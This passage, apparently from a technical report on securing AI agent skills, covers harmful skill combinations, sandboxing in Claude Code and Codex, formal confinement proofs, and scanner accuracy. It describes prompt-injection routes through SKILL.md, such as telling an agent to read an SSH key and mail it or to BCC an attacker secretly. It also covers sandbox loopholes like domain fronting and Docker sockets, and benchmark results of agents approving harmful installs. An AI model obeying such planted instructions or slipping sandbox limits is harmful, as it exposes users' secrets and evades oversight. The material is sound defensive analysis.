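Permissions from different skills can also combine. Suppose a user installs a second skill, statement-finder, which locates bank statements on her laptop but can't send anything. Invoice-mailer can send email but can't read the statements. In a session with both, the agent can find a statement with statement-finder and email it with invoice-mailer. Each manifest looks reasonable on its own, and SkillGuard as described wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it checks actions against the permission list for the whole session, which includes both manifests.

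Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test of such combinations in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. In its first part, one skill could only find things, such as a file or device, and another could act on them. This part had 150 cases, each with five trials per condition, and a trial counted as harmful only if the second skill changed the thing the first had found. No trials were harmful when the agent had neither skill or only the first, and 1.4% were harmful when it had only the second. When the agent had both skills and an ordinary request that didn't tell it to combine them harmfully, an average of 33.6% of trials were harmful across nine models.

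The low figures for single skills result partly from the design, since a skill that can only read can't change anything. The differences among models are more informative, because the same pair of skills can be dangerous with one model and nearly harmless with another. The rate was 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 48.1% for GPT-5.5, but only 4.4% for GPT-5.4 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Models that resist this kind of combination don't necessarily resist others. In the second part of the test, a skill that appeared to do security reviews endorsed a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. Across five models, the average rate of harmful installation rose from 1.1% without the endorsement to 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 100%, while Opus 4.6's reached 25.2%. A permission manifest for the reviewing skill wouldn't reveal the danger, because writing "this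 looks safe" takes no special permission. The runtime could still require the user's approval for every installation, even if another skill had endorsed it.

In the third part, agents decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and personnel. They approved 15.7% of requests when the context was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was related, and 34.0% when another skill had given advice that sounded like an approval but wasn't one. All three parts used simulated environments, so the rates may differ in real runtimes with their own permission rules.

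The number of possible combinations grows quickly as a user installs more skills. Xie and colleagues offer a rough formula for the chance that at least one of them leads to harm:

R = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Here N is the number of possible sequences of skills and r is the average risk of each. With 20 skills, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% risk, R would be about 32%. The formula treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't, and Xie and colleagues present it only as an approximation. Still, it shows why checking each skill separately becomes less adequate as the collection grows.

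*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) also argues for assessing the whole set of installed skills. But its experiments cast some doubt on whether combinations cause the harm. In one control, models complied with harmful requests most often when no skills were installed (17 of 18 trials). The paper concludes that a combination of skills makes certain actions available, but the model's disposition determines whether it takes them. An agent with a shell and a network connection can already do a great deal without skills.

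Checking the installed skills together is still useful when they add access that the agent wouldn't otherwise have. An installer could compare the manifests and warn that statement-finder reads bank records while invoice-mailer sends mail. Such warnings would be common, because many useful skills read private data and many others contact a server. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) studies how an attacker could use interactions between individually harmless skills to cause a chosen harm. A user can avoid the problem without new software by sending invoices in a session that has only invoice-mailer loaded, with runtime permissions that keep the agent away from her bank statements.

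## Running skills in a sandbox

Unlike SkillGuard's hook, a sandbox can control a script while it runs. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files, network addresses and secrets that a program can access. The limits apply every time the program tries to open a file or a connection, regardless of the instructions in SKILL.md or the model's output. Anthropic notes that they apply even if an approved command "does more than its name suggests". Users can take the limits from a permission manifest or write their own.

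### What the operating system blocks

For file limits, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or a Linux program called bubblewrap. A sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Reading is much less restricted. By default, the command can read almost the entire computer, including SSH keys, the private keys that log a user in to other machines. A user of invoice-mailer could tighten this in her personal settings file:

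```
"sandbox": {
  "enabled": true,
  "failIfUnavailable": true,
  "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["~/"],
    "allowRead": ["~/invoices/outgoing",
                  "~/.claude/skills/invoice-mailer"]
  },
  "network": { "allowedDomains": ["api.mail.example"] }
}
```

When two read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies, so send.py can open the invoices and its own folder but nothing else in her home directory. If it tries to open ~/.ssh/id_ed25519, it gets an error. Any program that send.py downloads and starts gets the same error, because child processes inherit the limits.

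Sandboxed commands also can't write to the files Claude Code loads its configuration from, including a project's skills folder. Without this rule, a script could add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox, or rewrite a skill after the user had verified its signature.

To limit network access, the sandbox lets the command connect only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections. The proxy checks each hostname against the user's list. With the settings above, send.py can reach api.mail.example, and Claude Code normally prompts the user about any other host. The strictAllowlist setting blocks other hosts without a prompt.

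File and network limits depend on each other. A script that can read an SSH key can upload it if network access is unrestricted, and a script with unrestricted file access can alter a startup file or a program that later runs with the user's full rights.

A sandboxed program may also try to act through an unsandboxed one. Docker, which runs software in containers, has a background service that other programs control through a Unix socket, a local communication channel. A command that can access that socket effectively controls the whole machine. On Linux, an optional filter blocks Unix sockets. On macOS, the sandbox blocks Apple Events, messages that let one application control another.

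### Keys that a script can use but not read

The mail key is harder to protect, because send.py needs it to work. Claude Code can remove a secret from sandboxed commands entirely, or it can mask it, which works like this for the mail key:

1. Claude Code replaces the key in the environment variable with a placeholder made for that session.
2. send.py puts the placeholder in its request to the mail service.
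3. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key, and forwards the request, but only to hosts the user has approved for that key.

A script that copied the placeholder to a log file or an attacker's server would not reveal the key, but it could still use the key to send any message through the mail service.

Masking depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Without that setting, the mail service receives the placeholder and rejects the request. Claude Code also protects only the credentials the user lists. It ignores masking rules in a project's own settings, because they could send a real key to a server the project's author chose.

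A proxy can also restrict what a credential is used for. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code on the web, the hosted version of Claude Code, keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox. A proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then attaches the token. A similar proxy for invoice-mailer could enforce a recipient limit. Claude Code supports custom proxies, but the user would have to build this one.

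OpenAI takes a simpler approach in the cloud version of Codex. According to *Agent approvals & security*, secrets are available during environment setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. This works for a key that downloads private packages during setup, but invoice-mailer couldn't send anything that needs the mail key.

### Around the script, the shell or the whole agent

A user can sandbox send.py alone, every shell command the agent runs, or the entire agent runtime.

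Anthropic publishes its sandbox software separately, and its `srt` command can wrap a single program. A sandbox around send.py can be very restrictive, because the script needs only a few files, one host and one key. But it applies only if the agent starts the script through `srt`. If the instruction in SKILL.md is still to run scripts/send.py directly, the agent will probably do that. Changing the instruction would invalidate the publisher's signature.

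Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to the shell. The agent's file tools, web tools, hooks and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) run outside it. To sandbox these too, the user can start Claude Code itself through `srt`, or run it in a container or in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system kernel.

The table applies to sandboxes that block access to the SSH key and allow connections only to the mail service, plus the model provider when the whole agent runs inside the sandbox.

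| Action | Around send.py | Around the shell | Around the whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| send.py opens the SSH key | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| send.py uploads invoices to another server | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent uploads them with curl | Not covered | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent opens the SSH key with its file-reading tool | Not covered | Not covered | Blocked |
| The agent uses an email tool on a remote server | Not covered | Not covered | Blocked unless the server's host is allowed |
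| send.py emails an invoice to the wrong customer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An attacker could combine a tool outside the sandbox with a permitted action inside it. For example, they could add an instruction to SKILL.md for the agent to open the SSH key with its file-reading tool and paste the contents into the next message "for verification". The shell sandbox doesn't cover the file-reading tool, so it wouldn't block this. Once the key is in the model's context, the agent can pass it to send.py as ordinary message text, and the script sends it through the permitted mail service.

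In Claude Code, a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings applies only to shell commands. A permission rule that denies reading ~/.ssh also applies to the file-reading tool, and Claude Code builds that rule into the sandbox as well. The permission rule is the better choice for a secret that the agent never needs.

Sandboxing the whole agent covers more but usually requires looser limits, because one set of rules has to allow everything the agent does. Claude Code, for example, has to contact its model provider and write to ~/.claude, which also holds configuration. Anthropic advises users to block writes to the configuration files, because a session could otherwise add hooks or permission rules that take effect unsandboxed at the next launch. It also notes that users can run the shell sandbox inside a container or virtual machine. For invoice-mailer, the container or virtual machine could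 keep the agent away from the rest of the laptop, while the shell sandbox limited send.py to the mail service.

### What Claude Code and Codex turn on by default

Claude Code's local sandbox is still off by default, according to its documentation in late 2026. OpenAI documented in June 2026 that Codex's sandbox is on by default.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On in the default permissions mode |
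| Where commands can write | Working directory and temporary folder, once on | Workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network | No hosts allowed at first, with a prompt for each new one, once on | Off |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Separate Windows sandbox |

By default, Codex would stop invoice-mailer from sending mail until the user approved network access. If she got tired of approving it and set `network_access = true`, commands could connect to any server, because `network_proxy`, which restricts destinations, is a separate setting that is also off by default. To limit connections to api.mail.example, she would have to turn on both settings and list that host. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox and a network policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

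OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex's default file restrictions mainly limit writing, but users can add rules that make local secrets unreadable. In folders without version control, which probably include most people's invoice folders, Codex recommends a read-only mode in which the agent asks before running commands. Codex also asks before using a connected tool that its developer has labeled destructive, so this protection depends on correct labeling.

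Users often want a sandbox because it reduces the number of prompts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The company didn't explain how it counted them, and the figure doesn't measure attacks prevented. Still, a skill like invoice-mailer does benefit, because Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking. For a user with 40 invoices, a sandbox with the right limits is a much better way to avoid 40 prompts than a header that pre-approves the entire shell.

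Several of Claude Code's defaults favor convenience over strict isolation. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, commands run without it unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. When a sandboxed command fails, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user gets a prompt, but an existing rule that approves the command also approves the unsandboxed retry. If a skill's allowed-tools line works like such a rule, a skill that lists all of Bash there could have its commands rerun outside the sandbox. The user can prevent these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, as in the example above.

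The defaults are weakest when the user turns off all permission prompts. In that mode, sandboxed commands can connect to hosts that aren't on the list unless a strict setting is on, and unsandboxed retries run without a prompt. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs and recommends isolating the whole agent.

### Can confinement be proved?

A mathematical proof that a skill can't exceed its permissions would be stronger than a list of settings. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, offers one, together with a tool called SkillFortify. The paper divides what a skill can reach into eight types of resource: files, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. For each type, a skill has one of four levels of access:

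NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

A capability is a pair (r, ℓ), where r is a type of resource and ℓ is a level. The declared capabilities are those in the skill's manifest. The required capability of an action is the lowest level that allows it. Sending data to a web service, for instance, requires (network, WRITE). By these definitions, invoice-mailer would declare:

| Resource | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
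| Files | READ | It reads invoices and a template. |
| Environment variables | READ | It needs the mail key. |
| Shell | WRITE | It runs send.py. |
| Network | WRITE | It sends messages to the mail service. |
| The other four | NONE | It doesn't use them. |

The sandbox permits an action that requires (r, ℓ) only if the declared level for r is at least ℓ. If invoice-mailer passed work to another skill, that skill could receive at most the capabilities in the table.

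The runtime theorem is one of two parts of the paper's confinement claim. It states that if a sandbox checks every action in this way, no action by the skill exceeds its declared level. The theorem assumes that the skill can't forge a capability and has no other source of access. The paper's attacker model also assumes that an attacker can't break a correctly built sandbox without a capability that permits escape. The proof is short because, under these assumptions, any action above the declared level would fail the check. Bhardwaj calls this a design theorem because it specifies what a future sandbox must guarantee. SkillFortify doesn't include such a sandbox.

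The second theorem covers SkillFortify's current method, which reads a skill without running it. SkillFortify infers the skill's capabilities from its files, such as network access from a web address or shell access from a shell command. Under the theorem, if every inferred access level is within the declared one, no operation in the skill's code exceeds the declaration. The proof works through the structure of the code, showing that two steps run in sequence stay within the limits if each step does, and that repeating a step in a loop adds no new kind of access.

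Bhardwaj acknowledges that the theorem's guarantee covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts. If send.py assembles a command from fragments of text while it runs, SkillFortify may miss that command, and the theorem then doesn't apply to it. The guarantee also excludes what a model does in response to plain-language instructions, which in many skills is nearly everything that happens.

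The resource types are also too coarse to protect the SSH key. In the paper's model, reading any file requires (files, READ). Invoice-mailer has declared both that and (network, WRITE), so it could read the key and send it to an attacker without exceeding its declaration. Bhardwaj writes that, within the model, a skill that passes the static check can't exfiltrate data. That claim is too strong for any skill that legitimately reads private files and contacts a server. The settings at the start of this section are stricter because they name folders and a host. Bhardwaj's argument could probably be extended to particular paths and hosts, but every declaration would then have to list them.

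The runtime theorem also assumes that the sandbox can identify which skill is responsible for each action. An agent's context can contain instructions from several skills, and the model may choose an action after reading all of them. If the model uses one skill to find a bank statement and another to mail it, it isn't obvious which skill's limits should apply. The paper leaves the interaction of skills to future work.

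The reported evaluation tested how well SkillFortify detects malicious files, not how well a sandbox works. Bhardwaj generated 540 examples, half of them malicious, in three formats. SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious examples (92.6%) and raised no false alarms. In the two formats based on SKILL.md, it caught 174 of 180 malicious examples. It missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker gives a public skill the same name as a private one, because detecting them requires a list of the private names.

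These figures lend little support to the theorems. Simple pattern matching accounted for all 250 detections, and tracking the flow of information added none. The harmless examples were also easy to classify, since Bhardwaj generated them to contain no malicious patterns, whereas real skills often run shell commands and contact servers for good reasons. The other experiments covered dependency resolution, trust scores, lockfiles and scanning speed, and none ran a skill under the proposed confinement.

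### Leaks, loopholes and broken tools

Even a correctly configured sandbox can leak data through a connection it allows. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the hostname that a program supplies, without looking inside the encrypted connection. A program may be able to exploit this through domain fronting, naming an allowed host to the proxy and a different host inside the encrypted request. If the user has allowed github.com, a program may be able to send data to an attacker's GitHub account without domain fronting. The model provider also receives whatever the agent itself reads, with or without a sandbox.

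In 2025, Anthropic wrote that sandboxing ensures that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary", which is much closer to what the mechanism can do.

One careless exception can undo the other limits. Claude Code's `excludedCommands` list holds commands that should run outside the sandbox. An entry that covered `python3` would let `send.py` run with the user's full rights. If an entry covered a script in the working directory, the agent could edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

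A project's settings file can also add such exceptions, so a developer who copies a stranger's repository may copy settings that weaken her sandbox. The example settings above wouldn't prevent this while they are in her personal file. If an administrator sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false centrally, or she passes that setting when she starts Claude Code, Claude Code ignores any repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

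Tight limits also stop useful software from working. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect because they don't use the proxy. Likewise, send.py couldn't connect if it sent email over SMTP with Python's standard library instead of through the mail service's web interface. Blocking the home directory could stop the script from starting if the user installed Python there. A later version that moved sent invoices to another folder would fail until she allowed it to write there.

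OpenAI describes the same trade-off in the design of its Windows sandbox, where overly strict limits on write access would mean constant requests for approval. After a few unexplained failures, many users will probably exclude the command from the sandbox or turn the sandbox off.

Users also have little to guide them toward better settings. Li and colleagues point out that without a required permission manifest, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is adequate. When a limit is too tight, the skill fails and the user can look for the cause. In Claude Code, the result of a blocked connection includes the host name, so a missing entry for api.mail.example is easy to find. A limit that is too loose produces no error, so the user may never learn that send.py could have read her SSH key.

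## Scanning skill text and code before installation

Before installing invoice-mailer, a user can check its folder for anything that looks harmful. A scanner reads a skill's text and code without running it and reports signs of harm. Some registries scan the skills publishers release, and users can run several of the same scanners themselves.

### What a scan verdict means

A scan verdict applies only to the files scanned and to the scanner's version, rules and settings at the time. If a scanner rates invoice-mailer 1.0 as clean, it found nothing above its threshold in those files. The verdict doesn't cover version 1.0.1 or a web page that the skill reads.

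The scan date matters because scanners change even when the skill doesn't. Antivirus companies add signatures, maintainers rewrite rules, and registries switch language models. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 1,477 skills, 886 of them malicious. One of the scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, caught 69% of the malicious skills with the model Qwen3.6 and 94% with GPT-5.4, so a badge that doesn't name the model omits important information. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, recommend that registries show each scanner's version and scope and mark inconclusive scans.

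A scanner's recall is the share of malicious skills that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends on both rates and on how common malicious skills are.

### Rules, code analysis and language models

The simplest scanners use fixed rules. They compare files with signatures of known malware or search for patterns, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions" or a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they catch only attacks their writers anticipated. In Yang and colleagues' test, ClawHub's own rule engine didn't block any of the 591 harmless skills, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones.

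Code analysis breaks a program into its operations and follows data through them. If a value starts in an environment variable and ends up in a network request, the scanner reports the flow, even if the value passes through several other variables. In send.py, it would find that the mail key goes to api.mail.example. The script is supposed to send the key there, but the flow looks the same whether the server belongs to a mail service or an attacker.

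A language-model reviewer reads the text and code and judges whether the behavior fits the skill's purpose. Some scanners put the whole skill into one prompt, while others use an agent that opens the files, lists possible problems and then reviews the list. In the same test, these reviews took 20 seconds to four and a half minutes per skill and cost from well under a cent to 55 cents.

Many scanners combine these methods, and how they combine them affects their errors. In Cisco's skill-scanner, a language model can add to the rules' findings but can't remove any. Adding the model raised recall from 36% to at least 88% and the false-positive rate from 12% to about 17%. SkillSpector's model stage can also discard findings. It lowered the false-positive rate with two of the three models tested but raised it with GPT-5.4.

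### Why instructions are harder to judge than code

Code has a fixed grammar, so a program can list most of the network calls in send.py, but not those the script assembles while it runs. A written instruction to send a copy of every invoice elsewhere can be worded in many ways, such as "keep the archive address informed", which contains no word that a sensible rule would forbid.

In one dataset that Yang and colleagues used, the attacks are written in plain language rather than code. With rules and code analysis alone, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of them and SkillSpector caught 11.8%. Adding Qwen3.6 raised these rates to 96.8% and 64.5%, respectively.

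Even a model that interprets an instruction correctly must also determine whether the instruction suits the skill. Sending a file to an outside address is invoice-mailer's job, but in a skill that summarizes spreadsheets it could be theft. Scanners often get this wrong. Of the false-positive findings the researchers examined, 36% concerned access to credentials, settings or other local data. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent its key to the service that had issued it, as invoice-mailer does with its mail key.

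Models also make the opposite mistake, noticing a threat and then explaining it away. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, missed malicious skills 412 times across the three models. In 324 of those cases, it had found the harmful behavior and then dismissed it. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may accept a plausible explanation for an action without seeing the action's effect, and an attacker can write that explanation into SKILL.md. The attacker can also address instructions to the reviewer. NVIDIA's SkillSpector prompt includes protections against such instructions.

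### ClawHub's VirusTotal check

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would scan every published skill with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that collects results from about 70 antivirus engines (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026).

Antivirus engines alone would have missed some of the worst skills. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a ClawHub skill called Yahoo Finance that no engine flagged, because the package contained almost no code. Its SKILL.md contained instructions for Windows users to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside, which was a trojan. The Mac instructions led to a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The account behind the skill had published more than 300 malicious skills.

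For this reason, the ClawHub check includes a feature called Code Insight, in which one of Google's Gemini models reads the whole package, starting with SKILL.md, and summarizes what it does. OpenClaw described the process like this:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into a ZIP file with fixed compression and timestamps, and adds a file with the publisher's details and the version history.
2. It computes the ZIP file's SHA-256 hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database.
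3. If the database already has a Code Insight verdict for that hash, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise it uploads the package for analysis.
4. ClawHub approves a benign skill automatically, puts a warning on a suspicious one but leaves it available, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans all active skills again every day.

Because the timestamps are fixed, packing the same contents twice gives the same hash. But the ZIP file also contains the publisher's details, so an exact copy of a malicious skill released by another account has a different hash and needs its own analysis.

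The daily scans help when new information about old files becomes available, for example when an antivirus company first recognizes a program as malicious a week after its release. They don't cover the page of sending rules that invoice-mailer might read, because the page isn't in the ZIP file.

OpenClaw called the check "not a silver bullet" and told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. It said that a harmful instruction in natural language won't trigger a virus signature, and that a carefully written prompt injection won't appear in a threat database. Code Insight reads the instructions, so it can catch some of these attacks, but it can make the same mistakes as other model reviewers.

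OpenClaw added SkillSpector to ClawHub's checks in June 2026, according to Mitchell (2026) in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*, and later added Tencent's scanner. A step called ClawScan now weighs the scanners' results together with the skill's origin and moderation history, and rates the skill Clean, Suspicious or Malicious.

### SkillSpector

NVIDIA uses its open-source scanner, SkillSpector, as one step in its own release process. *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists the scanner's 68 patterns in 17 categories, including prompt injection, data theft and missing permission declarations. By default, the scanner uses rules and code analysis. Users can add a language model to compare the skill's description with its code and filter out some false alarms. According to the project's README, *SkillSpector*, the scanner can't read text in images or analyze compiled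 code, and it may miss patterns in languages other than English.

The scanner assigns 50 points to each critical finding, 25 to each high one, 10 to each medium one and 5 to each low one. It adds up the points and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill has executable scripts. Any score above 50 gets the recommendation DO NOT INSTALL.

Invoice-mailer would probably fail the scan. One rule treats any flow of credentials from an environment variable to the network as critical, so send.py alone would score 50 × 1.3 = 65. An altered send.py that also sent every invoice to a second address would match the same rule and could get the same score. The model stage might clear the unaltered version if it classified the mail key as something a mail service needs.

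Published error rates for SkillSpector vary so much that a figure means little without its test set and mode.

| Test set | Mode | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven datasets combined (Yang and colleagues) | No model | 52% | 17% |
| The same | With Qwen3.6 | 69% | 7% |
| The same | With GPT-5.4 | 94% | 22% |
| SkillTrustBench (Li, Ying and colleagues) | No model | 82% | 28% |
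| The same | With a model | 91% | 45% |
| MalSkillBench (Li, Ying and colleagues) | No model | 47% | 21% |
| The same | With a model | 53% | 21% |
| One set of disguised skills (Li, Ying and colleagues) | No model | 100% | 80% |
| The same | With a model | 100% | 93% |

The scanner flagged nearly everything in the set used for the last two rows, so its 100% recall there is not very impressive. These rows are also the least typical. On the two ordinary benchmarks, SkillSpector raised far fewer false alarms but missed 9% to 53% of the malicious skills. Li, Ying and colleagues compared SkillSpector with their own system, which both reads and runs skills, so they had an interest in the result. But Yang and colleagues, who weren't promoting a new scanner, also found large differences between modes.

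In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running SkillSpector without a model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at their small company, Workloft. The scanner reported 276 findings rated high or critical, not counting 5,174 from one rule that fired on software bundled with two plugins. They read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, including those about two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, some from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to tell the agent not to obey it.

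They then planted ten malicious skills of their own. A gate that blocked any skill with a high or critical finding stopped nine. The tenth sent environment variables to a remote server from a JavaScript file, which SkillSpector rated only medium because its data tracking didn't cover JavaScript. The scanner's default cutoff, a score above 50, would have let four of the ten through. But the stricter gate would also have blocked 41 of the firm's 107 harmless items, so Alfred and Bob treat a block as a reason for a person to review the skill, not a rejection. They also suspect that one planted skill, a plain-English request to send data out, would have passed if it hadn't mentioned a .env file, where developers often keep secrets.

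### How often three scanners agree

If scanners make different mistakes, a registry could run several and compare the results. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines three scanners' ratings of 67,453 skill versions on ClawHub as of May 31, 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their employers' own registry and scanner.

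| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| ClawHub's static rules | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| At least one | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| All three | 468 | 0.7% |

Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one scanner. For any pair of scanners, the skills that both had flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that at least one of the two had flagged.

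That figure slightly overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flags so many skills that its overlap with the static rules couldn't exceed 13.5% even if it flagged every skill they did. It flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and the static rules are a better comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They both flagged only 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

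The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal is best at recognizing known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector mostly reports broad access and unclear disclosure. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. A registry that blocked only the skills all three scanners flagged would therefore have stopped at most 14 of the 206. If it had blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would have lost more than half its catalog and still missed 50 of them.

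ClawScan's verdicts are also an imperfect standard for judging scanners, because a language model produced them, partly from the scanners' own output. Xiong and Zhang instead had two people with experience in software security examine 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scan results, then settle their disagreements. The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a concern that deserved human review, which is a much lower bar than malice. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, about 24% deserved one. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

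### How many alarms are right

The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends on the share of malicious skills in the registry (p), the scanner's recall (r) and its false-positive rate (f):

share of alarms that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 5% are malicious, close to the 5.2% with "likely malicious intent" that NVIDIA cites from a study of 42,447 skills. A scanner with 100% recall and an 80% false-positive rate would flag all 500 malicious skills and 7,600 of the 9,500 harmless ones. About 6% of the flagged skills would be malicious, barely more than the 5% in the whole registry, so a user would learn almost nothing from a flag.

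The same error rates gave a much better result in the SkillSentry test, where 56% of SkillSpector's alarms were right without a model, which implies that about half of the test skills were malicious. NVIDIA reports about 87% precision (the share of alarms that are right) for SkillSpector with a model, but this figure is also hard to apply to a registry because precision depends on the share of skills that are malicious.

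Malicious skills may also be much rarer than 5%. Yang and colleagues cite a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, or 0.16%. The table applies both shares to 10,000 skills. It also includes the best combination Yang and colleagues tested, the skill-vetter scanner running on Qwen3.6, which had 93% recall and a 6.3% false-positive rate.

| Scanner | Malicious skills | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
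|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% recall, 80% false positives | 500 | 500 | 7,600 | 6% |
| 100% recall, 80% false positives | 16 | 16 | 7,987 | 0.2% |
| 93% recall, 6.3% false positives | 500 | 465 | about 600 | 44% |
| 93% recall, 6.3% false positives | 16 | 15 | about 630 | 2% |

Even for the best scanner in the test, about 98% of alarms about the rarer threat would be false. Its error rates can also vary. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter flagged 31% of the harmless skills.

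Nobody knows the true share of malicious skills. The 157 are only the ones researchers confirmed, so there were probably more. But Yang and colleagues reviewed those 157 and judged only 95 to be clearly malicious and 34 to be harmless.

When the same researchers collected SkillSpector's reports from ClawHub, it had recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills. If 5% of the registry is malicious, at most about 11% of those recommendations can be for malicious skills, even if SkillSpector caught every one. If 0.16% is malicious, the maximum is about one in 290. Many of the other recommendations may still be useful as warnings about broad access or careless handling of secrets, but a user who reads DO NOT INSTALL will probably think the scanner has found an attack.

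A clean result can be more informative than an alarm. If 5% of skills are malicious, the better scanner in the table passes about 8,900 harmless skills and 35 malicious ones, so a skill that passes has about a 0.4% chance of being malicious, down from 5%. This assumes that the attacker hasn't prepared for the scanner. Several scanners are open source, so an attacker can run them privately and revise a skill until it passes. In published tests, most scanners missed deliberately disguised skills.

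False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, checking 8,100 alarms would take 1,350 hours, while checking the better scanner's 1,065 alarms would take about 180. Some designers accept the false alarms and use the scan only to decide what people should read first. For example, *SkillScreen* (2026) scores each skill's text and sends high-scoring skills to human review.

Automatic blocking needs a much lower false-positive rate. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, even a scanner that caught every malicious skill would need a false-positive rate of about 0.16% for half of the skills it flagged to be malicious. In Yang and colleagues' test, only ClawHub's rule engine came close, with no false positives among 591 harmless skills, but it missed 93% of the malicious ones.

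## Test runs in an instrumented environment

A test run shows what happens when an agent uses a skill. A scanner doesn't show this, though it can report that send.py contains code for sending a key to a server. Before release, someone installs the skill in an isolated environment and gives an agent a task that calls for it. Monitoring software usually logs the files that the agent and the skill's scripts open or change, the programs they start and the servers they contact. The environment contains fake secrets, so stealing them does no damage.

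A clean test run of invoice-mailer is evidence only of what the skill did in that run. For example, it might show that on October 1, with a particular runtime and model and three sample invoices, version 1.0 read three PDFs and sent three messages through api.mail.example. Unlike a scan, which covers all the files it reads but not their behavior, a test run covers behavior, but only in the situations somebody tried. The tester vouches for the record. Others can repeat the run with the same files and settings, although the agent may act differently the second time.

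### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used test runs to separate malicious skills from merely suspicious ones. In January 2026 they collected skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They searched the files for 14 patterns associated with attacks, using a language model to help with the written instructions, and then ran the skills that matched.

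| Stage | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 |
| Did something suspicious in a test run | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 |

Each skill ran in its own Linux container with fake API and SSH keys and a 60-second limit. The researchers invoked it three to five times with different inputs, some of which a model had written from the skill's description. They recorded network traffic, file changes and system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or a connection. A skill went to the reviewers if it showed warning signs, such as sending out a fake key or contacting a server that its documentation didn't mention. The reviewers didn't confirm 605 of these skills as malicious. Most of the 605 were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and security testing programs,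 whose normal work resembles an attack.

One confirmed skill closely resembles an altered invoice-mailer. It instructed the agent to BCC an attacker's address on outgoing messages and not to mention this to the user. One publisher, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, so statistics about the whole group largely describe one campaign.

Liu and colleagues treat the registries' removal of all 157 skills as independent support for their labels. This support is fairly weak, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malicious, and Yang and colleagues later judged 34 of the skills to be harmless.

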